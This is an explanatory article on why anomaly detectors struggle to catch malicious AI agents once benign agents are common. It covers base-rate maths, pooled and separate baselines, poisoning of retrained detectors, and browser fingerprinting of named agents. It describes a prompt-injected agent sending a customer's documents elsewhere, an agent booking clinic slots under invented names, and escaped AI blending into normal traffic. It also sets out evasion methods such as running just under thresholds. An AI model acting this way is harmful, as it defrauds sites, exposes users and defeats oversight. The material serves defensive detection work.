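# Anomaly detection for malicious AI agents when agent traffic is normal

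## What anomaly detection assumes about normal traffic

Anomaly detection means learning what normal activity looks like and flagging what departs from it. Banks use it to find stolen cards, websites to keep out automated abuse, and companies to spot intruders on their networks. On websites and in payments, normal activity was long assumed to come from people. A bot, meaning any program that sends requests without a person acting at each step, was suspect unless it was on a short list of known exceptions such as search engines. But people now use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, to browse, shop, write code and call online services for them. If a detector treats automation as a warning sign, it will flag some of these tasks as attacks, but if it ignores automation, it loses one of its most useful signals.

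### How a detector works

The operator of an anomaly detector first collects events, such as logins, card payments or requests for web pages. The detector uses these events to learn a baseline, a description of normal activity that may be an average and a spread, a statistical model or a set of typical sequences. It then scores each new event by its distance from the baseline. If the score passes a threshold set by the operator, the event triggers an alert, a block or a further check.

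Suppose visitors to an online shop open an average of four pages a minute, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of two. A visitor who opens five pages in a minute is half a standard deviation above the average, and one who opens thirty is thirteen above it. A detector with a threshold of four standard deviations flags only the second visitor. Lowering the threshold to two would catch slower programs that copy the shop's prices, but it would also flag every customer who opened more than eight pages in a minute. Researchers describe this trade-off with the detection rate, the share of malicious events that a detector flags, and the false positive rate, the share of benign events that it flags.

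The order of events can matter as much as their number. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) lists anomalies that earlier researchers had defined for sequences of events: an event new to the detector, a new combination of familiar events, and a combination that has occurred before but only rarely, for example less than 5% of the time. It adds sudden changes in rate, because the number of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) can be unusual even when each packet is ordinary.

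The main alternative to anomaly detection is signature matching. Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, compares incoming packets with stored patterns of known attacks. A match identifies the attack, but someone must have seen that attack before its pattern could be written. Anomaly detection was meant to catch attacks that nobody had yet described.

Current products often combine anomaly detection with matching against known threats. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web, checks requests against a growing database of malicious fingerprints, which are sets of traits that identify a kind of client. A machine-learning model makes most of Cloudflare's detections. Large customers can also switch on an anomaly detection engine, which Cloudflare says records a baseline of a site's own traffic and looks for outliers.

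### Denning's model and the case against it

The idea goes back to Dorothy Denning's "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (1987), which started from the premise that exploiting a system's weaknesses "involves abnormal use" of it. Denning's system used audit records, which log who did what to which file or program, to build statistical profiles of users' habits. Someone trying to break in might produce an abnormal number of password failures, and someone using a stolen account might log in at an odd hour or from an odd place.

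One of the statistical tests Denning proposed flags any observation more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. The test assumes nothing about how the data are distributed, because by Chebyshev's inequality at most 1/*d*² of observations lie that far out. At *d* = 4, that is at most one in sixteen. Denning also gave recent behaviour more weight, since habits change, and she expected a good choice of profiles and statistics to keep false alarms under control. She left open whether the method would catch most intrusions and whether it could distinguish them from other unusual behaviour.

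Nineteen years later, Gates and Taylor complained that researchers had carried Denning's premise from single computers to whole networks almost unchanged. They counted nine assumptions in this research, the most basic being that attacks are rare, that attacks look unusual, and that unusual activity is suspicious.

Gates and Taylor questioned the assumption that attacks are rare, citing a study of logs from over 1,600 sites that projected about 25 billion intrusion attempts a day across the internet. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, on one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 remote machines each probed 25,000 or more of the laboratory's addresses. They made some 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. Gates and Taylor acknowledged that these figures depend on counting scans (automated probes for reachable services) as attacks, and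 that some organisations regard scanning as only a nuisance. The figures do not establish that successful break-ins were common.

Their case that attacks need not look unusual rests on work with detectors on single computers. Researchers found a detector's blind spots and then reshaped attacks to fit inside them. The researchers only hypothesized that this approach would also work on networks.

The best evidence concerns the third assumption, that unusual activity is suspect. A 1990 study of one university department's network traced every anomaly it found to an innocent cause, including a faulty machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. A 2005 study sorted network anomalies into eight classes, only four of which could be malicious. The rest included equipment outages and flash crowds, which are surges in traffic when many people visit a site at once.

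Gates and Taylor also questioned whether clean training data exists, since real traffic already contains attacks and a detector trained on it can learn to treat them as normal. They doubted that "malicious" means the same thing everywhere. A military site may forbid file-sharing software that a university regards as routine, so an alert that is valid at the military site would be a false alarm at the university. Similarly, some website owners now welcome AI agents and others forbid them.

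### The added assumption that legitimate activity is human

None of the nine assumptions is that normal activity comes from people. Such an assumption would have been implausible, because computers generate much network traffic automatically, and one study that Gates and Taylor cite found web crawlers among the ordinary heavy users. Websites and fraud teams added this assumption because their customers were people and a program at the login page was usually a sign of abuse.

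Bot-detection products still reflect the assumption that legitimate traffic is human. Cloudflare's machine-learning model estimates the probability that a client is human, for example the chance that it would pass a test meant for people, and converts the result to a score from 1 to 99. Site owners use the score to decide whom to challenge or block, which makes sense as long as human traffic and legitimate traffic are nearly the same. Cloudflare has long kept a directory of verified bots, so the assumption always had exceptions, but a list of known crawlers is much easier to maintain than a list of every customer's assistant.

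Financial firms have the same difficulty. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a survey of 300 leaders in US financial services by Fingerprint, a company that sells device identification. In the survey, 61% said their organisations still detect automation with code that runs in the visitor's browser or app. But 40% said their main fear was losing customers by mistakenly blocking legitimate AI assistants, so for those firms automation alone is no longer enough reason to block a visitor.

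A legitimate agent can also look more anomalous than a careful attacker. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) contrasts a person shopping for a camera, who might open five tabs, with an agent doing the same task, which can request thousands of pages in seconds. This is an illustration without measurements, but a detector built on human browsing speeds would flag that agent at any sensible threshold.

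### Four kinds of automated client

Crawlers collect pages in bulk, on a schedule, with no user waiting for the result. Some gather text for training AI models and others index pages for search. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare could sort by purpose in June 2026 were for AI training, and that more than 36% came from crawlers that mix several purposes.

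When someone asks a chatbot a question, it may retrieve a few pages to answer it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each run a separately named bot for these requests, so a site owner can block the training crawler and admit the assistant (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*).

Browsing agents click, type and submit through a web browser, on the user's machine or in the cloud. Agents that use an ordinary browser send no bot name, so controls that rely on names miss them. Meta's Muse, a personal agent fully available since 22 September 2026, runs inside its own virtual machine in a data centre. DataDome, a bot-protection company, found that Muse's requests rose and fell through the day as human activity does, but 99.3% of those it sampled came from cloud and content-delivery networks. Older rules would classify the timing as human and the address as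 a bot's. About 8.9% of the sampled requests reached sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms.

Coding agents write and run programs, usually from a command line, and often reach online services through an API, the interface a service offers to other software. They may never request a web page. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, the payments company Stripe reports that agents issue 70% of the commands used to access its data through an API. That figure covers all kinds of agents, not just coding agents, but it suggests that counts of web page requests miss much of what agents do.

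### How much of the traffic is automated

The most quoted figure for automated traffic dates from June 2026, when Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that automated systems made 57.5% of requests for web content. Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the company's public dashboard, defines the measure as a share of requests for HTML pages. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* points out that this leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, games and email.

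It also counts every bot, including search crawlers, monitoring tools and attack scripts. Some reports confused this total with agent traffic. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave a nearly identical number, 57.4%, as the share of "agentic bots". Prince added to the confusion by writing that bot, crawler and agent all mean the same thing (The Decoder, *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*). In Cloudflare's data for 2025, AI bots averaged only 4.2% of page requests, while other bots were already ahead of people at the start of the year. A later estimate from the device-detection company 51Degrees is higher, at 13%, but still far below half (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*).

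The share of bots also depends on which requests are counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports, from Cloudflare's data, that bots made 35.49% of requests of all types in the third quarter of 2026. The gap probably arises because a person's browser requests many images and scripts after each page, and a crawler can skip them.

Both shares depend on a detector's classification, which Prince called "a bit messy". Cloudflare's *Bot classes* defines scores from 1 to 29 as bot traffic and scores of 30 or higher as human, so an agent that imitates a person well enough is counted as human. Changes in the scoring can also move the shares. On 24 September 2026, the bot share of all requests jumped by about two points in a day, with jumps on the same date in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker attributed this to a change in classification,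 since visitors in three unrelated countries seldom change their habits overnight.

DataDome's counts look more specific to AI, though they cover only its own customers, more than 75,000 sites according to *DataDome says bad bot traffic jumped 124%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The company recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% from the previous quarter, and two Meta crawlers made 49.7% of them. Browsing agents made 58.2 million requests in September, under 1% of an average month's total but up from 12.5 million in August. Muse alone added 19.5 million in its first nine days. Because browsing agent traffic grew so quickly, a baseline learned in August would have been out of date by October.

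On 30 September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) repeated the company's claim that automated traffic makes up more than half of what reaches its sites, and named AI agents as the fastest-growing part. The same announcement promoted tools for controlling and charging those visitors. *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) cites Akamai's report of a 300% rise in bot traffic last year. Akamai and DataDome both sell bot protection. All these firms profit when site owners worry about bots, and none of them can observe the whole web. Their agreement that automation is growing is believable, but the exact percentages deserve less trust. The small figure for browsing agents may be the most relevant to detection, because those agents visit the logins and checkouts where fraud detectors work.

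### Malicious, hijacked and misbehaving agents

A malicious agent is one whose operator intends fraud, intrusion or other abuse. For example, a thief with a list of stolen passwords might send an agent to try them at a bank's login page and move money out of any account that opens. The operator can choose the agent's name and disguise. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare: Machine Traffic Could Hit 1,000x Human Traffic In 5 Years*, reports that the site's largest supposed AI crawler was a scanner searching for credentials under a nonprofit's name. The scanner may have been an ordinary script, but a malicious agent could borrow a name just as easily. In Fingerprint's survey, 79% of the financial leaders said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers.

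A hijacked agent belongs to a legitimate user but follows an attacker's instructions. Suppose a customer asks an agent to compare insurance quotes, and one of the pages it reads contains hidden text telling it to send the customer's saved documents to another address. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. If the agent obeys, the request comes from the customer's real account and usual software, so it would pass a check on who sent it.

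A misbehaving agent has a legitimate operator and does harm that nobody asked for, so there is no attacker to find. For example, a patient might ask an agent to get an early appointment at a busy clinic, and the agent might reserve a dozen slots under invented names to improve the odds. The clinic's system would record something close to booking fraud, even though the patient wanted only one appointment.

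## How benign agents weaken a detector

Benign agents can weaken a detector even if attackers don't change their methods. A detector that treats automation as suspicious will flag the agents, so real attacks become a small share of its alerts. The operator can prevent this by adding the agents' activity to the baseline, but the baseline then covers a wider range of behaviour, and some attacks fall inside it.

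### Bayes' rule for alarms

An analyst who opens an alert wants to know how likely it is to be a real attack. That likelihood is the detector's precision, the share of flagged events that are malicious. It depends on the detection rate *r*, the false positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*, which is the share of all events that are malicious before any detector has looked. Malicious events that the detector flags make up a share *br* of all events, and benign events that it flags make up a share (1 − *b*)*f*. Bayes' rule divides the malicious flags by all the flags:

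precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces the rule with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

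Axelsson then applies the rule to a computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each leaves ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If the detector flags every intrusion record and raises a false alarm on one benign record in 100,000, its precision is 66%. At the same false positive rate, cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers precision only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. The analyst would then see about 1,000 false alarms a day and 20 real ones. Axelsson concludes that a detector's usefulness depends mostly on how well it suppresses false alarms.

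Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so Axelsson turned to studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. Axelsson could compare only a few published anomaly detectors, but all of them had false positive rates at least ten times higher than the scenario allowed.

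More recent figures come from a working security operations centre, the team that reviews an organisation's alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts that the centre received between 2018 and 2022, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% were connected to a true attack. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. AI agents did not cause these alerts, which mostly predate them, but many of the false alarms that agents cause are of the same kind.

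*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) explains why it is so hard to limit false alarms from learned detectors. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, as in spam filtering. An anomaly detector learns only from normal examples, so it works only if they cover all normal activity, and network traffic is too varied for that. Even on a single network, the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can vary widely within hours without any attack.

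Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that mistakes do more harm in security than in fields such as product recommendation. They recommended aiming a machine-learning detector at a narrow, well-understood kind of attack, since narrower activity varies less. Agents make activity vary more, because the same customer's account may now make four requests in one minute and forty in the next, depending on whether the customer or an agent is using it.

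### A million sessions

A hypothetical website receives 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10,000 are malicious automation such as password guessing. Its detector looks for signs of automation and flags 95% of automated sessions and 0.5% of human ones. If 1,000 sessions come from benign agents and the other 989,000 from people, the detector flags 9,500 malicious sessions, 950 benign agent sessions and 4,945 human ones, for a precision of 61.7%.

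Now suppose customers use agents for more tasks, so that 200,000 sessions come from benign agents and 790,000 from people. The detector flags the same 9,500 malicious sessions, but also 190,000 benign agent sessions and 3,950 human ones. Precision falls to 4.7%. The detection rate is still 95%, so a test that only replayed known attacks would not reveal the drop in precision.

| Benign agent sessions | Benign sessions flagged | False positive rate | Precision | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
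|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,895 | 0.6% | 61.7% | 160 |
| 10,000 | 14,400 | 1.5% | 39.7% | 65 |
| 50,000 | 52,200 | 5.3% | 15.4% | 18 |
| 200,000 | 193,950 | 19.6% | 4.7% | 5 |

The likelihood ratio in the last column is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. The odds of malice after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. On this site the odds before any flag are 1 to 99, so a flag with a ratio of 160 raises them to about 1.6 to 1, while a flag with a ratio of 5 raises them only to about 1 to 20.

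In the problem Axelsson described, precision was low because attacks were rare. Here the base rate of attacks stays at 1% in every row, and precision falls because the false positive rate rises with the agents' share of benign sessions. If that share is *a*, the overall false positive rate is 0.95*a* + 0.005(1 − *a*), the average of the rates for agents and humans weighted by their shares. Once agents make up about half a percent of benign sessions, they cause as many false alarms as all the human visitors.

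Better bot detection would not help much. A perfect detector of automation, which flagged every automated session and no human ones, would flag 210,000 sessions on the busier site. Only 10,000 of these would be malicious, so its precision would be 4.8%. To restore precision to 61.7% while catching 9,500 attacks, the site could have only 5,895 false alarms. Human sessions would account for 3,950 of those, leaving 1,945 for the 200,000 benign agent sessions, so the detector would have to flag under 1% of benign agents and 95% of malicious ones. If both kinds of agent get similar automation scores, no threshold can do that, because a threshold that does not flag 99% of the benign agents would also miss about 99% of the malicious ones. The detector needs other evidence to distinguish them.

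### Exclusions

When a rule raises too many false alarms, security staff usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule doesn't fire. Benign agents give them new reasons to add exclusions. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) reports that rules that used to fire "almost exclusively on malicious activity" now fire on benign coding agents.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracks exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. One typical exclusion stopped a rule about deleted scheduled tasks from firing when a machine account deleted them, because each upgrade of Microsoft's Defender antivirus had triggered the rule. Over nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The paper estimates that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Maintainers add exclusions to solve immediate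 problems, but nobody is responsible for the work needed to remove one, which is finding out what it was for and whether anything now depends on it.

Some exclusions are also easy to exploit. Among those that depend on a file's path, 64.1% would cover any program with the right filename, even if its author had no special access to the machine. An exclusion for a popular AI agent would have the same flaw if it relied on a name the agent gives itself. These figures describe a shared public collection of rules, and a company may manage its private rules better. Still, an operator who excludes agents this year should expect the exclusion to remain after those agents are no longer in use.

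### How a pooled baseline hides attacks

An operator who does not want to flag benign agents can include them in the training data, which produces a pooled baseline learned from people and agents together. Suppose human accounts on a site average 4 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 2. A detector trained only on these accounts that flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average has a threshold of 10 requests a minute. An attacker who uses a stolen account to make 50 requests a minute is 23 standard deviations above the average, well beyond any sensible threshold.

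Then agents begin operating 20% of the accounts, averaging 40 requests a minute with a standard deviation of 15. The pooled average becomes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2. The pooled variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of the spread within each group, 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 15² = 48.2, and the gap between the groups, 0.8 × 0.2 × (40 − 4)² = 207.4. The pooled standard deviation is therefore about 16, and the threshold rises to about 59. The attacker making 50 requests a minute is now only 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so the detector doesn't flag it.

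An attacker who stays at 25 requests a minute, far faster than any person on the site, passes even more easily. The baseline also describes agents poorly. If their speeds follow a bell curve, about one benign agent in ten still exceeds 59 requests a minute and triggers an alert.

Agents operating just 1% of accounts raise the threshold from 10 to about 17, and at 14% it rises above the attacker's value of 50. If a group makes up a share *q* of the data, its average can never be more than √((1 − *q*)/*q*) standard deviations above the overall average, however strange its behaviour, because the group's own distance from that average inflates the standard deviation. For a group that makes up a tenth of the data, the limit is exactly three, so its average can never exceed a three-deviation threshold learned from the pooled data.

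Statisticians have long called this masking. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, describe how outliers can distort a conventional fit so much that it no longer flags them. Their remedy is to fit the majority of the data first and then measure how far each point lies from that fit. One simple version replaces the average with the median, and the standard deviation with a scaled median distance from the median. On the invented site, if human speeds follow a bell curve, this lowers the threshold to about 13, so the attacker at 50 is flagged again, but so are about 96% of the benign agents. The method recovers the human baseline by treating agents as outliers, which brings back the false alarms of the million-session example. If agents ever operated more than half of the accounts, the method would fit the agents instead and treat people as outliers.

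### Separate baselines need a trusted label

The obvious fix is to learn a separate baseline for each kind of actor. On the invented site, the threshold for human accounts returns to 10 requests a minute, and the threshold for agents is 40 + 3 × 15 = 85. An account labelled human that makes 50 requests a minute then triggers an alert at once. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that steady automated activity in authentication logs can become statistically normal to a learned model and still be implausible for a person. A detector can use that implausibility only if its data identify the account as one a person is supposed to be using.

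The label therefore has to be trustworthy. If agents declare themselves, an attacker can too, and a false declaration raises the limit from 10 to 85. Inferring the label from behaviour is not reliable either. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to find unapproved AI agents on a Windows computer. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service unrelated to AI. They tested 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine benign workloads, five times each. Two rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checked which remote service a program was contacting, flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most of the runs.

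Canale and Soulis say that their test is too small to rank detectors, but it does show what evidence a label needs. Their method of identifying the remote service also has gaps. If a provider shares its delivery network with unrelated services, the detector can attribute a connection to that provider for only one to five minutes. Cryptographic signing is a proposed way to label web agents more reliably.

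A single baseline for all agents is also loose, because it has to cover both shopping assistants and data-collection tools. The operator can instead learn a baseline for each account, service or device. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes such a design, which flags, for example, a person using a new device, a service contacting a destination for the first time, and unusual volumes of data read. The paper argues that only this approach can reveal an attacker who uses legitimate tools and valid credentials.

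Individual baselines also cause false alarms while people are still adopting agents. When a customer who has always made about 4 requests a minute starts using an agent, their rate jumps to 40, which is 18 standard deviations above their usual rate. To the site, this looks like a thief taking over the account with a script.

Even if all agent traffic is labeled correctly, a detector will miss the attacker who uses an agent to send 50 requests a minute, because that rate is only two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average for agents. A hijacked agent is even harder to detect, since its label is accurate and its account has a genuine history.

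### Retraining on contaminated data

Normal activity changes, so operators retrain their detectors on recent data. Gates and Taylor warned that this data may already contain attacks. *ACORN-IDS* (2026), which proposes a way to keep an intrusion detector up to date, treats this as the realistic case. It assumes a small clean set and a larger unlabelled stream that mixes normal activity with attacks.

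Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Antidote* that when a detector learns normal behaviour from live data, adversaries may manipulate that data so that the detector misses a later attack. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?*, a 2019 survey of anomaly scoring, describes an attacker who feeds fake data to a self-updating detector. Each piece stays within the range the detector accepts, but differs enough to shift its threshold.

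Suppose the invented site retrains its agent baseline every week on all the agent traffic that raised no alert. An attacker controls 5% of the agent accounts and runs them exactly at the threshold, which starts at 85 requests a minute. The threshold rises to 95 after one week and 99 after two, and eventually settles near 104. If the attacker controls 10% of the accounts, the threshold rises to about 103, 118, 130 and 140 over the first four weeks and never settles. The turning point is again a one-tenth share. A group that large can never be more than three standard deviations above the average, so the detector cannot reject it however high its request rate goes.

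Few attackers could control a tenth of the accounts on a large site, but an attacker might control a tenth of a narrow category, such as users of a new agent in its first weeks. Finer baselines create more such categories.

Attacks can contaminate the training data without anyone planning it. On the busier version of the million-session site, an analyst opens about 21 flagged sessions for each malicious one. A tired analyst who dismisses alerts in bulk will dismiss some attacks along with the benign agents. If the site then retrains on dismissed alerts as examples of normal activity, those attacks become part of the baseline. Retraining only on checked data avoids this, but a small checked set goes out of date quickly when the mix of agents changes from month to month.

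Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that gradual growth can defeat more careful methods too. Khilar built detectors for groups of accounts that together copy a language model's abilities by querying it, with thresholds based on whole past weeks of traffic. When a campaign grew slowly through those weeks, every detector's detection rate fell sharply, two of them to nearly zero.

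### When malicious and benign agents look alike

A cleaner baseline or better labels could improve the detectors discussed so far. But all detectors share a limit, even those built with exact knowledge of how benign and malicious agents behave.

The limit depends on the total variation distance between two distributions. To find it, take any set of possible observations, compare the probability that a benign agent produces something in that set with the probability that a malicious one does, and choose the set that makes the difference as large as possible. The distance is 0 if the two kinds of agent produce identical observations and 1 if they never overlap. A detector raises its alarm on some particular set of observations, so the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate cannot exceed this distance. *Blind to What They Can Fix*, a paper on self-improving agents, states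 the standard bound:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + total variation distance

The million-session site needed to flag 95% of malicious agents and under 1% of benign ones. According to the bound, no detector can do that unless the total variation distance is at least 0.94, which means the two kinds of agent must look different nearly all the time.

Request speed alone falls far short of this. Suppose benign agents average 40 requests a minute and malicious ones 50, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. The total variation distance is about 0.26. If the detector may flag 1% of benign agents, the bound limits its detection rate to 27%, and the best possible detector reaches only about 5%. To catch 95% of the malicious agents, it would have to flag about 84% of the benign ones. *Who Wrote This?* explains that detectors of AI-written text have the same problem, because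 moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other without reducing the overlap between the distributions. More training data can bring a real detector closer to the best possible one but can't make it better than that.

The limit applies only to the information the detector receives. A site that also records which pages an agent opens, in what order and with what result may find a larger difference between malicious and benign agents than in speed alone. Watching for longer can also help if each agent's speed varies independently from minute to minute. Averaging over 25 minutes would then cut the standard deviation from 15 to 3, and the best detector would catch about 84% of the malicious agents at a 1% false positive rate. But if the spread comes from some agents being habitually fast and others slow, watching for longer doesn't help. Khilar shows more generally that a detector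 can eventually find a persistent campaign if its weekly activity differs at all from normal weeks, though smaller differences take longer to detect.

Khilar also shows how benign behaviour sets the threshold for detection. Ordinary users also act in groups, for example when a class works on the same homework, and a monitor can detect a coordinated campaign only when it stands out more than all of these groups. Suppose that in 20% of weeks some ordinary group behaves exactly as the campaign does, and the detector may raise a false alarm in only 1% of weeks. Because the detector can't tell the two apart, it would flag the ordinary group as often as the campaign, so it can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Khilar's theory also predicts that the threshold rises as benign groups become more numerous, but the evidence for this is weaker, because one detector's threshold stayed flat as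 the population grew. If the prediction holds for agents, every new team that runs a fleet of them for legitimate research or price comparison would make a malicious fleet harder to detect.

An attacker can aim for this overlap. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. The experts favoured anomaly detection, but warned that an advanced AI could blend in with normal behaviour. The report rates continuous activity at a pace no human could keep as weak evidence, because it is easy to mimic. A malicious agent can now blend in by behaving like an ordinary agent, which takes much less effort than imitating a person's pauses and mouse movements, as it had to when most normal traffic was human.

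A detector can fail even when malicious traffic can be told apart from benign traffic. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) simulated groups of up to 10,000 clients that mapped out an online service together, with each client making only three harmless-looking requests. One detector caught every attack of the kinds it had trained on, with no false positives, but only 3% of attacks of new kinds. Another added up weak signs over time and caught 85.7% of the attacks by groups of 10,000, also with no false positives. The traffic contained much of the evidence needed to catch the attacks, but the first detector had learned the wrong differences. The clients were simple scripts on a synthetic service, so real agents could be easier or harder to catch.

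Tavakkoli and colleagues show that if attacks and benign activity produce the same observations and are equally common, a detector can do no better than chance. The defender then has to obtain new information about who is allowed to do what, reveal less to every visitor, or accept some losses. For example, a clinic that cannot tell a patient's agent from a scalper's could ask for a patient number before showing its open appointments.

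## Detecting automation on websites

Before a website asks for a patient number or any other credential, it receives the visitor's network address, then the opening message of an encrypted connection and the name of the browser. Once the page has loaded, a script can also record the browser's settings and how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Most of these signals distinguished people from bots because the two used different equipment. An agent that operates a customer's own browser uses the customer's equipment, so most of the signals look the same as when the customer is browsing. Experiments published in 2026 found that agents still type, scroll and click very differently from people, but the experiments were small and took place on test sites.

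### Signals from the connection and the browser

Network addresses were useful evidence of automation because people connect from homes, offices and phones, while many bots run on rented servers in data centres. To find out how much of that difference remains, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent 12 automated tools to test sites with different defences (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Six were agents and the rest were older scripts and browser-automation programs. The researchers ran some of the agents on two laptops, which they also used to browse the sites by hand for comparison. They collected 1,383 usable visits.

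The agents on the laptops connected through the same network as the researchers, so their IP addresses did not distinguish agents from people. For the cloud agents, an IP-reputation service classed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as belonging to hosting companies, but only 1% of Skyvern's and 2% of those used by the ordinary cloud version of Browser Use. Skyvern and Browser Use both advertise connections through home networks in the United States.

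A cloud agent also hides the customer it works for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how servers now receive requests from an intermediary, and the user is no longer visible to them. A site that limits the number of requests from each address may therefore treat hundreds of customers of one agent service as a single very busy visitor.

When a visitor's software opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The list depends on the program, and a widely used method called JA4 condenses it into a short code. This helped sites detect simple bots, which relied on programming libraries that send different lists from the browsers people used. The code can expose a script that falsely claims to be Chrome, but not an agent that uses Chrome. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, agents on the laptops often had the same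 code as a person using Chrome, while ChatGPT Agent, which ran in the cloud, had a code that no other tool shared. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared 12 people with scripts and agents on three shopping tasks. Scripts and agents built with the same tool had identical codes, and ordinary Chrome had the same code as several of the automated visitors.

Each request also carries the name and version of the browser. Sites could use this to detect bots because people rarely change it, while many bots either announced themselves or kept the default name of their tool. An agent inside the customer's browser sends the customer's usual browser name. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, both reported the version of Chrome on the researchers' laptops. Sites can still detect a false browser name or version by comparing it with what a script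 on the page finds. Crawl4AI, for example, declared an older browser version than the one the script detected. ChatGPT Agent also signs its requests cryptographically, and a signature is much harder to fake than a name.

A browser fingerprint combines details that a script can read from the browser, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. People's computers differ in these details, while bots often run on identical machines with few fonts or plugins. Cloud agents still fit that description. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) separately measured the same values in *FP-Agent*.

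When an agent runs on the user's own machine, its fingerprint mostly reflects that machine. Wang and colleagues found that three agents, OpenAI's Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use, produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac. None of the students in their study shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students had used their own computers, and the team warns that people and agents may well share fingerprints in practice.

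Fayolle and colleagues had more success with browser fingerprints, which they used to identify almost every tool, including those on the laptops. Automation software can change small details, such as the browser's response to a permissions query. Settings meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect because they created contradictions between details. But every local visit came from one of two Linux laptops, so the classifier may have learned peculiarities of those set-ups. The researchers say their results may not apply to other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

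Challenge puzzles relied on tasks that were easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or choosing pictures. Some agents now pass every puzzle and background check that Fayolle and colleagues tried, so a correct answer is no longer good evidence that a person is present.

Xu and Li propose a puzzle with the opposite purpose. A site built for agents may want to admit them and exclude simple scripts, which can send junk at almost no cost. Their program fills a template with invented facts to produce a report of about 600 to 1,100 words, then asks a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of 800 such questions correctly, while two text-matching scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. The models used an average of about 1,650 tokens (the units of text they process) per correct answer, while the server took about a third of a millisecond to create and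 check a question. Passing the test suggests that a language model took part, but it doesn't show why the visitor came, and Xu and Li acknowledge that a malicious agent would pass too.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

Behavioural signals come from the way people physically type and move a mouse. Fingers take time to travel between keys and sometimes hit the wrong one, and a hand moves a mouse along an uneven path. An agent produces its clicks and keystrokes through software, even when it shares the customer's browser and network. Its input therefore differs from a person's unless its developers deliberately imitate people.

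Wang and colleagues studied automation detection using seven agents. Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern ran on the team's computers, and ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus ran in the cloud. Each agent made 1,000 visits to a test site, split among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks in 546 sessions. Every visitor received a separate copy of the site, so the team knew who was visiting.

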